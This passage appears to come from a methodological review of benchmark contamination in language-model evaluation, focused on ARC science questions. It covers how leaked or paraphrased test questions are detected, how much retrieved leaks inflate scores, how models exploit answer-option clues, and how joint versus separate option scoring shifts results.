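The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. But high similarity may only mean that two texts are about the same topic. Yang and colleagues found that an encoder had difficulty distinguishing a paraphrased question on US history from other questions on US history, so they used the encoder only to select the most similar texts and had GPT-4 judge whether each one was a rephrased copy. Two different school science questions about minerals would probably cause the same difficulty.

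Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used this method on 260 GB of training data for the open model Olmo 3. Their main results concern programming problems, not science questions. They took the 0.1% of texts most similar to each problem and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether 100 of them from each part of the data were duplicates. Between 60% and 85% of the texts with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, but almost none were at the low end of the selected range. Searching beyond the closest match found duplicates for more problems. The most similar text was a duplicate for 28.4% of problems from the competition site CodeForces, while 75.9% had at least one duplicate among the top 100 texts.

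The researchers then applied the standard filters to the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. This is strong evidence that paraphrases escape exact matching, but it exaggerates the weakness of the filters, because Olmo 3's developers had already used similar ones to remove many of the duplicates that such filters can catch.

The judge makes mistakes too. Spiesberger and colleagues compared its judgments with their own on 190 pairs. It recognised at least 96% of exact and equivalent problems, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem contained the other. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs.

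A judge that wrongly accepts only 5.5% of non-paraphrases can still produce mostly false alarms, because so few of the pairs it examines are real paraphrases. Suppose a judge with these error rates examines the five most similar passages for each of the 1,172 Challenge test questions, 5,860 pairs in all, and 100 of them are real paraphrases. It would find 96 of these and wrongly accept about 317 other pairs, so fewer than a quarter of the accepted pairs would be real. Spiesberger and colleagues sensibly had a stronger model check every pair that the first one accepted.

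*MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) applied a similar procedure to questions extracted from university textbooks. It compared each question with the five most similar ones from a range of exams, which did not include ARC, and used a language model to decide whether any of the five was a paraphrase of it. This removed 76,927 of 728,767 questions, or 10.6%. The share was about 25% in biology and medicine but only 4% in mathematics. One possible reason is that the exams included several large medical ones. Another is that two people writing a question about the same biological fact often write nearly the same question, whereas two mathematics problems usually differ in their details. If the second reason is right, some of the removed questions were written independently of the exams.

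### When a textbook states the tested fact

Suppose a geology textbook, whose writer never saw the exam, contains the sentence "Luster is a property of a mineral that can be determined just by looking at it." The sentence states the answer to an exam question, so it counts as coverage rather than as a leaked question.

The overlap measures cannot distinguish the textbook sentence from the leaked copy that has "simply" instead of "just". Each contains none of the question's 50-character strings, one of its six 8-grams and four of its nine 5-grams, so any threshold on these measures will flag both or neither. The method of Li and colleagues would probably flag the textbook sentence as a leak with the answer attached, since the sentence contains 13 of the 14 words in their query.

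*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* flagged 106 questions from SciQ, another science exam, in FineWeb-Edu. It attributes these matches to encyclopedic passages that the exam and the corpus share, not to leaked answers.

Searching by meaning can make the problem worse, because a good encoder should place a question close to a sentence that answers it. The result then depends heavily on how the judge is told to define a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a text as a duplicate if it supplied the insight needed to solve the problem. This may be reasonable for programming puzzles, but in school science it would count passages in every good textbook as duplicates of exam questions.

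The wrong options are a better clue, because a copied exam page will usually list them, while a textbook has little reason to mention luster, mass and hardness together as possible answers to one question. But options can also mislead. Yang and colleagues give two different algebra questions that offer the same four combinations of "True" and "False", which is enough for an n-gram search to match them. Many science questions likewise share the options "solid", "liquid" and "gas". A match on both the question and its options is therefore much stronger evidence of a leak than a match on either alone.

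Annotators can call a text a leaked question if it poses the question or reproduces its options, and a stated answer if it only asserts the fact. Flashcards and study guides will still be hard to classify. A card with "mineral property you can see" on one side and "luster" on the other may come from the exam or from any geology course, and often nobody can tell. Annotators should put such unclear cases in a separate class, so that readers can see how much the total depends on them.

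### Reading a sample by hand

People should read some of the matches to count the false alarms, and they should also search by hand for some of the questions that the programs called clean. Many studies omit this second check, but without it they cannot estimate how many leaks they missed. The corrected share of leaked questions is

$$\text{leaked} = f\,a + (1 - f)\,b$$

Here *f* is the share of questions that the programs flagged, *a* is the share of flagged questions that readers confirm as leaks, and *b* is the share of unflagged questions for which readers find a leak.

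Suppose the programs flag 340 of 1,000 questions. Readers check 100 of these and confirm 95. They then search for 100 of the 660 unflagged questions, trying several wordings for each, and find five leaks. The estimated total is 356 leaked questions, with 323 among the flagged questions and 33 among the rest. The second figure is less certain because the 95% interval for *b*, the share of unflagged questions that leaked, runs from about 2% to 11%, or 14 to 74 missed questions. Checking 400 unflagged questions instead of 100 would roughly halve the width of that interval.

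## Measuring how far leaked text raises a score

A corpus can contain copies of a third of an exam's questions and still hardly change a system's score, because a leak only helps where the system would otherwise have answered wrongly. The inflation of a score, in percentage points, is

$$\text{inflation} = f\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{removed}})$$

Here *f* is the share of questions that leaked, *a*<sub>leak</sub> is the system's accuracy on those questions when it can retrieve the leaked text, and *a*<sub>removed</sub> is its accuracy on the same questions when it cannot.

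Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions leaked, and a system gets 190 of those 200 right with the copies and 150 right without them. The inflation is 0.2 × (95 − 75) = 4 points. A stronger model that gets 190 right with the copies and 186 without them gains 0.4 points. Inflation cannot exceed *f* × (100 − *a*<sub>removed</sub>), where *f* is the fraction of questions that leaked and *a*<sub>removed</sub> is the percentage of them the system gets right without the copies, so this limit falls as models improve.

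### Why the second accuracy needs a re-run

An ordinary test gives *a*<sub>leak</sub>. To find *a*<sub>removed</sub>, researchers have to remove the leaked text and retest the system on the same questions.

Many studies skip the second test and use the accuracy on clean questions instead. This works only if the leaked and clean questions are equally difficult. Suppose a fifth of the questions are leaked, and the leaks raise the system's accuracy on them from 60% to 85%. If it also gets 85% of the clean questions right, the comparison shows no effect, even though the leaks raised the overall score by 5 points. If the leaked questions are easier than the rest, the comparison shows inflation even when the leaks had no effect.

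The re-run need not take much compute. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, searched their corpus once and kept a long list of documents for each question. They then applied each filter to these lists rather than to the whole corpus, and gave the model the top three documents that remained. The next-best documents replace the deleted ones, as they would if the leaked text had never been in the corpus.

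### Removing leaks from Google results

Lyu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind using Google search. For each question, they took the first ten results, cut the pages into pieces of up to 512 words and gave Llama 3.1 8B the three pieces that an encoder ranked highest. In the filtered version, they deleted every paragraph that shared a 13-word sequence with the question. They also blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers publish test sets, often with the answers.

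The exams were MMLU; MMLU Pro, a harder version with ten options per question; and GPQA, graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web.

| Exam | Questions | No text (%) | Unfiltered results (%) | Filtered results (%) | Share of the gain that vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 62% |
| MMLU Pro | 1,400 | 39.8 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 55% |
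| GPQA | 448 | 29.9 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 41% |

On MMLU, for example, unfiltered results raised the score by 4.2 points and filtered results by 1.6. If the filter removed all the leaked text and nothing else, that text raised the score by the difference, which is 2.6 points on MMLU, 3.6 on MMLU Pro and 1.4 on GPQA.

The MMLU figure amounts to about 148 questions, too many to be due to chance. On GPQA, the model answered about six fewer questions correctly with the filter, which could easily be due to chance, so we can conclude little from the 41%.

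The experiment may also understate what a better-equipped system would find. Many sites, including the flashcard site Quizlet, blocked the program that downloaded the pages. An agent with a full web browser might get past some of these blocks.

### What a 13-word rule removes and misses

The filter also deletes some legitimate text. Some MMLU questions quote a long passage and ask about it. If the passage comes from a historical document or a statute, the filter deletes the matching paragraphs of the original, even though a student could properly consult them in a library. Any resulting loss of accuracy then counts as inflation. To estimate this error, researchers could look at questions with no known leak and count how many answers the filter changed.

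The rule also misses leaks. It would keep a copy of the mineral question in which "simply" replaces "just". And because it deletes paragraphs rather than whole pages, it can remove a question and leave "The correct answer is luster" in the next paragraph.

These errors work in opposite directions, so the shares in the table are neither upper nor lower limits. They are still good evidence that text overlapping with the exam accounted for much of the gain from Google on MMLU and MMLU Pro.

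Passing such a filter does not prove that a corpus is clean. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on competition mathematics with a corpus of worked reasoning. After 13-gram filtering, long overlaps fell to zero, but the retrieved documents still had a high cosine similarity to the test problems. The paper reasonably points out that a search program is supposed to find related text, but a paraphrased copy of a test problem would produce the same pattern.

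### Filtering a fixed corpus

Lyu and colleagues' own corpus, CompactDS, has 380 billion words from filtered web pages, Wikipedia, books, educational texts, academic papers, mathematics sites, code and question-and-answer forums. Averaged over five exams, the same model scored 48.3% without retrieved text, 51.3% with filtered Google results and 55.1% with CompactDS.

But the researchers filtered the two sources differently. From CompactDS they deleted only paragraphs whose Jaccard similarity to a test question exceeded 70%:

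$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*A* and *B* are the sets of 13-word sequences in the question and the paragraph. The numerator is the number of sequences that appear in both sets, and the denominator is the number that appear in either.

This rule can miss an exact copy. A 40-word question has 28 sequences of 13 words. If a 100-word paragraph contains the whole question followed by the answer and an explanation, it has 88 sequences, including all 28 from the question. The similarity is 28/88, or 32%, so the paragraph stays. The similarity would exceed 70% only if the paragraph had no more than 11 words besides the question. The rule used on the Google results would delete the paragraph.

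Some of CompactDS's advantage over Google may therefore come from leaks that CompactDS's weaker filter missed. Those leaks are unlikely to explain all of it, because the MMLU Pro score was only 46.4% even with unfiltered Google results, against 53.1% with CompactDS. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to both.

In an appendix, Lyu and colleagues report how filtering affected eight of the collections in CompactDS. Scores fell slightly on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval, a set of admission and professional exams. They rose slightly on GPQA and considerably on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers suspect that repeated wording in the retrieved passages had interfered with the model's step-by-step reasoning. If leaks had inflated the GPQA and MATH scores, filtering would probably have lowered them. The small falls on the other three tests could mean that the collections contained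 few leaks or that the filter missed most of them.

Shao and colleagues compared no filter with two filters of different strengths on MassiveDS, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, using Llama 2 7B as the reader. The standard filter removed documents with a Jaccard similarity of at least 80% to the test text and, for language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), also those that shared 32 tokens in a row with it. The more aggressive filter removed any document that shared eight tokens in a row with the test text.

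Stricter filters made language modelling clearly worse but hardly changed the score on Natural Questions. In the main experiments, which used the standard filter, retrieval raised that score from 26.6% to 34.6%. Shao and colleagues suggest that the corpus contained few leaked copies of Natural Questions. They may be right, but the result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the questions are short search queries with answers of a few words, and a filter that requires a long shared sequence has little to match.

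### Leaks found during a live search

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a name for leaks that reach a system through its search tool during a test. The definition covers only text derived from the test itself.

Three search agents made by Perplexity were tested on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert-level questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA. A simple program flagged a question if an agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the exam's name. It flagged about 3.4% of the questions on HLE, 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA.

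The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the flagged questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies on Hugging Face raised the HLE score by about 0.034 × 15, or half a point. Leaks in general probably raised it by more, because the agents could still find copies on other sites.

The re-run showed that the leaks had helped one agent, Sonar Deep Research, on GPQA. This was not apparent from comparing scores on flagged and unflagged questions, because the agents had done no better on the flagged ones, and in some cases worse.

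Han and colleagues also tried limiting the search to pages from before each exam's release. This lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, but such filters depend on the dates a search engine has recorded. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found date filters insufficient for tests that must exclude later information, and recommends frozen, time-stamped copies of the web. Even a perfect date filter would not be enough for ARC, because it would exclude copies of the 2018 data file but some of the school exams were public years earlier.

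### Three grades of leak on medical exams

Wang and colleagues examined leaks on six medical and scientific exams in more detail. They distinguished three grades:

- Metadata leakage: a search result's address points to a dataset or an exam-preparation site.
- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent opens a page that contains both the question and its answer.

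The metadata grade is very broad. Its list of suspicious addresses includes any that contain "quiz", "question" or "test", and it flagged about three quarters of the questions on MedMCQA, an exam for Indian medical graduates.

The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro judged whether each page contained an explicit answer. People who checked its decisions confirmed about 95% of the leaks it reported on MedQA, a US licensing exam, and all of those it reported on Medbullets, another exam. On Medbullets, the model also found 83% of the leaks that people found, but that figure is based on at most a dozen cases.

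The table shows how the agent Tongyi Deep Research did on MedMCQA.

| Questions | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a leak | 533 | 90.2 |
| Metadata only | 934 | 84.4 |
| Metadata and question context | 115 | 61.7 |
| Metadata and explicit answer | 324 | 97.5 |
| All three grades | 183 | 90.2 |
| Whole exam, with web search | 2,089 | 87.3 |
| Whole exam, without web search | 2,089 | 72.5 |

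The agent found an explicit answer for 507 questions, or 24% of the exam, and got about 95% of those right. The inflation formula also requires the agent's accuracy on the same 507 questions without the leaked pages, which the paper does not report. The table lists three substitutes for that figure.

| Substitute for accuracy without the leak | Accuracy (%) | Implied inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
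| Questions with no sign of a leak | 90.2 | 1.1 |
| All questions without an explicit answer leak | 84.7 | 2.5 |
| Whole exam without web search | 72.5 | 5.4 |

The estimates differ by a factor of five, and none is reliable. The first two assume that leaked and other questions are equally difficult. The third also removes legitimate medical pages, so it measures everything web search contributed, not only the effect of the leaks.

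Questions for which the agent finds leaked text are probably harder than the rest. An agent may stop after a few searches on an easy question, but a hard one keeps it searching and gives it more chances to open a page containing the exam. This could explain why accuracy was only 61.7% when the agent found the question without the answer, since reading a question again should not make it so much harder.

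Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's provisional answers just before and just after it found an explicit answer. On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 19% to 79%. Both figures cover the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain the rise. But the researchers counted a step without a provisional answer as wrong, and the agent might have found the right answer later anyway. The rise shows that the agent used the leaked answers, but it exaggerates how much they added to the final score.

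The paper's main estimate, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE, is that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of a leak. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so those leaks could have added at most 2 points, unless the judge missed some. The same subtraction on MedMCQA gives 87.3 − 90.2, or about −3 points, as if leaks had lowered the score.

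In a smaller test of Google's Gemini Deep Research, a high leak rate came with little score inflation. The agent visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search, including any help from leaked answers, added only two percentage points.

### When removing text does more than remove a leak

Re-running a test without the leaked text can overstate how far that text raised the score if the remaining text misleads the system. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) showed this with hard research questions and a fixed collection of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models then answered an average of 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without any search tool.

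In the inflation formula, such a drop lowers *a*<sub>removed</sub> and makes the leaks appear to have raised the score more than they did. The experiment was extreme because it removed all supporting text, not just copies of questions. But the ARC Corpus also contains misleading text, so a smaller drop could happen on ARC. Researchers should therefore also report the closed-book score on the leaked questions. If accuracy after filtering falls below that score, the text that replaced the leaks probably caused some of the apparent inflation by lowering accuracy.

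### Questions that remain in the weights

A model that memorised a question in training can still answer it after the filter has deleted every copy from the retrieval corpus. This raises *a*<sub>removed</sub>, so the measured inflation covers only what the retrieved copies added beyond what the model had memorised. A model that had memorised the whole exam could therefore show an inflation of zero.

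In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leaks in training by inserting test questions into the training text of small models, which they trained from scratch. They used questions from seven exams, including ARC's Easy Set but not its Challenge Set, and held out 10,000 for comparison. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of the questions inserted four times, 82% of those inserted 12 times and 95% of those inserted 144 times.

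These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 model. Most current models train on far more text, and the effect of leaked text fades as training continues. In a model with 124 million parameters, 144 repetitions of a question no longer affected accuracy after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

Bordt and colleagues found similar fading in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. They inserted four copies of each question partway through its training, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On the ARC Easy Set, the model's accuracy was no longer significantly different from before.

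Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each update. The share of an early update that remains after *T* later steps is

$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{T} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

Here *γ* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and *λ* is the strength of the decay. With typical values of 0.0003 and 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of what was there, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left. In the experiments, models forgot test questions even faster. Bordt and colleagues use the same formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the data from the first 10%.

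Models may remember ARC questions for longer than these figures suggest. They remembered questions best when the repetitions were spread evenly through training, and a popular exam question that appears on many websites will tend to recur that way. Models also did not completely forget the questions when the researchers repeated the same training text instead of supplying new text.

Experiments that remove leaked text from training data have found small effects. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM-baseline, removed text matching MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, and trained a new 7-billion-parameter model for each test. Scores did not fall. About a third of the Challenge questions appear nearly word for word in this same collection, so a high leak rate in training text does not by itself show that a score is inflated. But the experiment did not cover ARC,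 and it removed only matching text, not paraphrases.

Fine-tuning is a later and much shorter stage of training, so the effect of leaks there has less time to fade. Fan and colleagues used a language model to remove paraphrased test questions from four fine-tuning collections. The average score fell by 1.6 points for one collection, fell by less than half a point for two others, and rose by 0.3 points for the fourth. They take the falls as confirmation that the filter removed leaks, but removing thousands of science questions also takes away useful training material. Removing the same number of questions at random and comparing the scores would help to separate the two effects.

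Some estimates of score inflation are too high to be possible for strong models. Reddy and Karmakar flagged 18.1% of the STEM questions they sampled from MMLU, and estimate that removing such questions would lower reported accuracy by about 5.4 points. But removing 18.1% of the questions can lower a 90% score by at most 2.2 points, which happens if the model answered all the removed questions correctly.

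### What can be said about ARC

No one seems to have published a removal experiment on ARC with retrieved text. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested 15 language models on Challenge questions without retrieval. Eleven models did better on leaked questions, which had appeared online with their answers, than on clean ones, and four did worse. Llama 2 70B, for example, got 56.7% of the leaked questions right and 45.6% of the clean ones.

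The published percentages imply that the 56.7% score is based on only about 60 leaked questions. Its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 68%, which includes the score on clean questions. The comparison also involved no re-run, so the leaked questions may have been easier.

The inflation formula at least gives an upper limit on the inflation. Li and colleagues found 24.1% of the Challenge test questions on the web together with their answers. The next table assumes that a system finds all of these copies and answers those questions correctly. It also assumes that these questions are as hard as the rest, and that without the copies the system would score the same as it does closed-book.

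| Closed-book score | Highest possible inflation (points) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 14.5 |
| 60% | 9.6 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 97% | 0.7 |

MMLU gives some idea of how close a real system might come to the ceiling. Using the same method, Li and colleagues found 24.3% of its questions online with their answers, almost the same share as for ARC. Llama 3.1 8B has a closed-book score of 68.9% on MMLU, so its ceiling is 7.6 points. The Google experiment suggests an actual inflation of about 2.6 points, or a third of that. If the same proportion held for ARC, leaks would add about 3 points for a model with a closed-book score of 60%, and about a quarter of a point, or three questions, for one at 97%. These are guesses based on another exam. A direct test, with one Google search for each Challenge test question, would cost about $6 at the price Lyu and colleagues paid, $5 per 1,000 searches.

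## Clues in the answer options and effects of the scoring format

A multiple-choice exam lists the right answer among wrong ones, so a system can gain points from clues in the options even if its corpus contains no leaks. The way researchers present the options to a model and convert its output into a choice can also change its score by 20 points or more. Neither effect involves corpus coverage or the reasoning that examiners want to test.

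### Answering without the question

Researchers test for clues in the answer options by hiding the question and showing the model only the options. Clark and colleagues tried this with AristoRoBERTa, one of Aristo's solvers, on all of Aristo's exams combined. It chose the right option 35% of the time, and 38% after they retrained it on options alone, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores were slightly higher on the twelfth-grade exams, which are not part of ARC, possibly because longer answers leave more room for hidden patterns.

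Some of the 38% is luck. Suppose a model recognises the right option for a share *s* of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest:

$$\text{options-only score} = s + \frac{1-s}{4}$$

A score of 38% then means that the model recognised the answer to about 17% of the questions.

Larger language models do better at choosing answers without seeing the questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three exams, including the Challenge Set, after showing them a few solved examples that also lacked questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam, the models clearly beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer letter.

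The researchers also trained T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on ARC's answer options alone. It scored close to the baseline, so stock words or phrasing probably don't reveal which options in ARC are right. The larger models must have drawn on knowledge from their training. On HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, T5-Large scored 72% without seeing the questions.

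In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models and 1,000 ARC questions. The paper doesn't specify whether these were Easy or Challenge questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right from the options alone. By the formula above, it recognised the answer to about 41% of the questions. Six other models scored 43–50% when they answered immediately and 44–54% when they reasoned first.

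### Guessing what the question was

One set of options was oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal. It rated a question about renewable resources as more likely on a school exam, and chose trees.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that a model that guesses the missing question from the answer options is using knowledge that the exam tests, not just a trick. They read 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers) from three models on ARC. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the original question 83% of the time. When it chose a wrong option, the guess matched only 9% of the time. Llama 2 70B was worse at guessing the question in the 2024 experiments. The researchers examined 43 cases in which it had invented an answerable question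 and chosen the right option, and the invented question matched the original in 42% of them.

Working out the question from the answer options is a kind of inference and takes some science, but it isn't the kind the exam is meant to test. A model that picks trees because they are the only renewable resource among the options has not shown that it can apply a general fact to a situation described in a question, such as a bicycle on a rough road. The model also benefits from having learned what examiners tend to ask.

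Memorization is another possible explanation. If a model was trained on the exam, the four options may be enough for it to reproduce the question. Both papers note that none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but a model could have memorized the gist without the wording. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger also tested for memorization by keeping the question and removing the options, leaving them blank or replacing all four with the right answer, so that only a model that had memorized the letter of the correct answer could do well. The models rarely beat the baseline. But this only tests whether a model can produce the letter from the question, so it doesn't rule out that a model could recall the question from the options.

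Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned the distinction into a rule for checking exams. They count a question as having a shortcut only if at least two of three strong models choose the right option without seeing the question, and the question the models infer differs in meaning from the real one. Their example has the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that chooses the can because soda is the only drink has used a shortcut, but a model that chooses it after inferring that the question is about recycling has not. In a test of this rule, GPT-5, acting as the judge, agreed with people on 82% of the questions. The rule is useful for finding questions that need repair, but it would miss a memorised question, because the question the model inferred would match the original.

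Some clues are easy to remove. One question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Given only the answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

### Whether models rely on clues when they can read the question

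A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it is given. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is the correct answer to one of the questions. A model that ignored the questions and chose the same option for both questions in each pair would score exactly 50%.

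They assembled 820 such questions from six collections, including ARC, and compared the rankings of 12 models on these and on the original questions. The rankings were almost the same. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so 0.88 means that about four pairs were in a different order.

Balepur and Rudinger conclude that models' ranks don't depend mainly on clues in the answer options. That seems right, but we learn less from it about the scores themselves, because clues that helped every model by about the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

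Clues in the answer options should affect the retrieval gain less than the raw score. They are present with and without retrieved text, so most of their effect cancels out when researchers subtract the score without retrieval from the score with it.

### Scoring the options separately or together

Language models can take a multiple-choice test in two common formats. In joint scoring, the model sees the question with all the options and picks a letter. In separate scoring, it never sees the options side by side. A program adds one option at a time to the question and calculates how probable the model finds that text as a continuation. Options differ in length, so the program often averages over the option's *n* tokens:

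$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here *q* is the question and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the option's *t*-th token. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, shows why some questions shouldn't be asked by showing the model each option without the others. One example is "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", with "puppy" as an option. "Puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse or an elephant. A model that sees only "puppy" can't tell whether it is the right answer.

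The program compares the scores afterwards, but they measure how likely each word is as an answer, not how heavy the animal is. Suppose the options are a puppy, a chicken and a lizard. The model gives a higher probability to answers like "elephant" and a low one to all three options. It might give "chicken" 0.04%, "puppy" 0.02% and "lizard" 0.01% (invented figures), perhaps because people write about chickens more often. The program would then record "chicken" as the model's answer, even if the model would have chosen the puppy when shown the full list.

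Borchmann estimates that 31% of Challenge questions and 21% of Easy questions can hardly be answered when each option is considered alone. GPT-4o sorted the questions, so these figures depend on one model's judgement. The measured effect on scores is clear, though. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on the Challenge Set when the options were scored separately and 93% when they were scored together. The table gives some of Borchmann's other measurements.

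| Model | Separate (%) | Joint (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 55.6 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 74.6 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 70.3 | 92.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 79.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 53.2 | 79.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2 | 91.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 47.3 | 86.6 | 39.3 |

The format also changes the ranking. Among the 12 models in the full comparison, Qwen 14B came last with separate scoring and fifth with joint scoring. Its score rose by 39 points with joint scoring, but only 31% of the questions need a comparison, so separate scoring must also have lowered its score on other questions.

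Part of the difference may come from clues in the answer options, which a model can exploit more easily when it sees all the options. Borchmann acknowledges this and that the order of the options can affect the choice, but still recommends joint scoring because people take the exam that way. That recommendation is reasonable for a school exam.

Developers rarely state which format they used, so Borchmann inferred it by running the models in both formats and checking which result matched the published score. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, but it had apparently switched from separate to joint scoring in between. With joint scoring for both models, the difference is about 12 points instead of 35.

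The same mistake can make retrieval appear to raise scores when it doesn't. Suppose a developer builds a retrieval system on Llama 3.1 70B, tests it with joint scoring and takes the closed-book baseline from a paper that used separate scoring. Even if the retrieved text made no difference, the system would score 93% against a baseline of 64%, an apparent gain of 29 points. Conversely, testing the system with separate scoring against a jointly scored baseline could make useful retrieval look harmful.

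Using one format for both tests solves this problem, but the size of the gain may still depend on which format is used. Language models tend to repeat words from their recent input. When each option is scored separately, a passage that mentions "hardness" may raise the probability of that option even if the passage doesn't answer the question.

Neither joint nor separate scoring measures very well whether a model could have produced the answer itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on competition mathematics, not ARC, because a program can check free-form answers there. It used Scott's pi, an agreement measure similar to kappa, to compare each format's results with whether Qwen2.5-7B had solved the problem without options. Agreement was 0.26 for joint scoring and 0.07 for separate scoring. Most errors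 in joint scoring were correct choices on problems the model could not solve without the options.

### Options in the search query

When a system searches with the question and each option in turn, the search itself helps select the answer. If a sentence in the corpus states the answer, the query with the right option matches it on words from both the question and the option, while queries with wrong options usually find only partial matches. The language model can then often choose correctly just by comparing how well the retrieved passages fit.

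For the mineral question, a search that includes "luster" might return a sentence about how a mineral's surface reflects light. A search that includes "hardness" might return one about scratching minerals with a nail. The model still has to connect reflected light with looking, but the search results already suggest what to compare. Without the options, a person searching for the answer would have to think of luster first.

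Adding the answer options to the search query also makes leaked questions easier to find, because a query with the question and all its options nearly matches the text of the exam page.

A control for the effect of including the answer options in the search query is to search with the question alone, keeping everything else the same, including the number of passages and the options the model sees when it answers. If most of the retrieval gain disappears, the options in the query were responsible for it. They may have let the search program rank the answers or find exam pages, but they may also have supplied a term that any search would need to find the relevant science. Reading the passages retrieved for a sample of questions would help distinguish these explanations.

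Researchers can also leave out the language model and choose the option whose query gets the highest search score, as AI2's retrieval solver did in 2018. A modern encoder might do much better than that solver, and its accuracy would show how many questions can be answered by search ranking alone.

### Adding four wrong options

Clark and colleagues also made the exam harder by giving each question eight options instead of four. They tried many wrong options until they found ones that fooled Aristo, then retrained the system on the new questions. Its scores fell by about 10% on average. They conclude that Aristo performs well but has some blind spots.

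Scores fall when questions have eight options instead of four partly because fewer random guesses are correct. A model that reliably answers 80% of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest scores 85% on average with four options and 82.5% with eight.

The remaining fall is hard to interpret because a program chose the extra options, and Aristo may have learned during retraining to recognise the kind of option the program tended to pick. The developers of MMLU Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, and these also seem to have introduced clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU Pro, where guessing gives only 10%.

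Adding options can also give a question more than one correct answer, as Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found with some questions in MMLU Pro. A model that knows the science can still lose points on such a question. If the same happened in the eight-option test, some of Aristo's apparent gaps in knowledge were faults in the questions.

### Removing the options

Asking for free-form answers removes clues in the options, the choice between scoring options separately or jointly, and the use of options in the query. Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) converted part of ARC to this format in *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* and called the result ARC-DA, for "direct answer".

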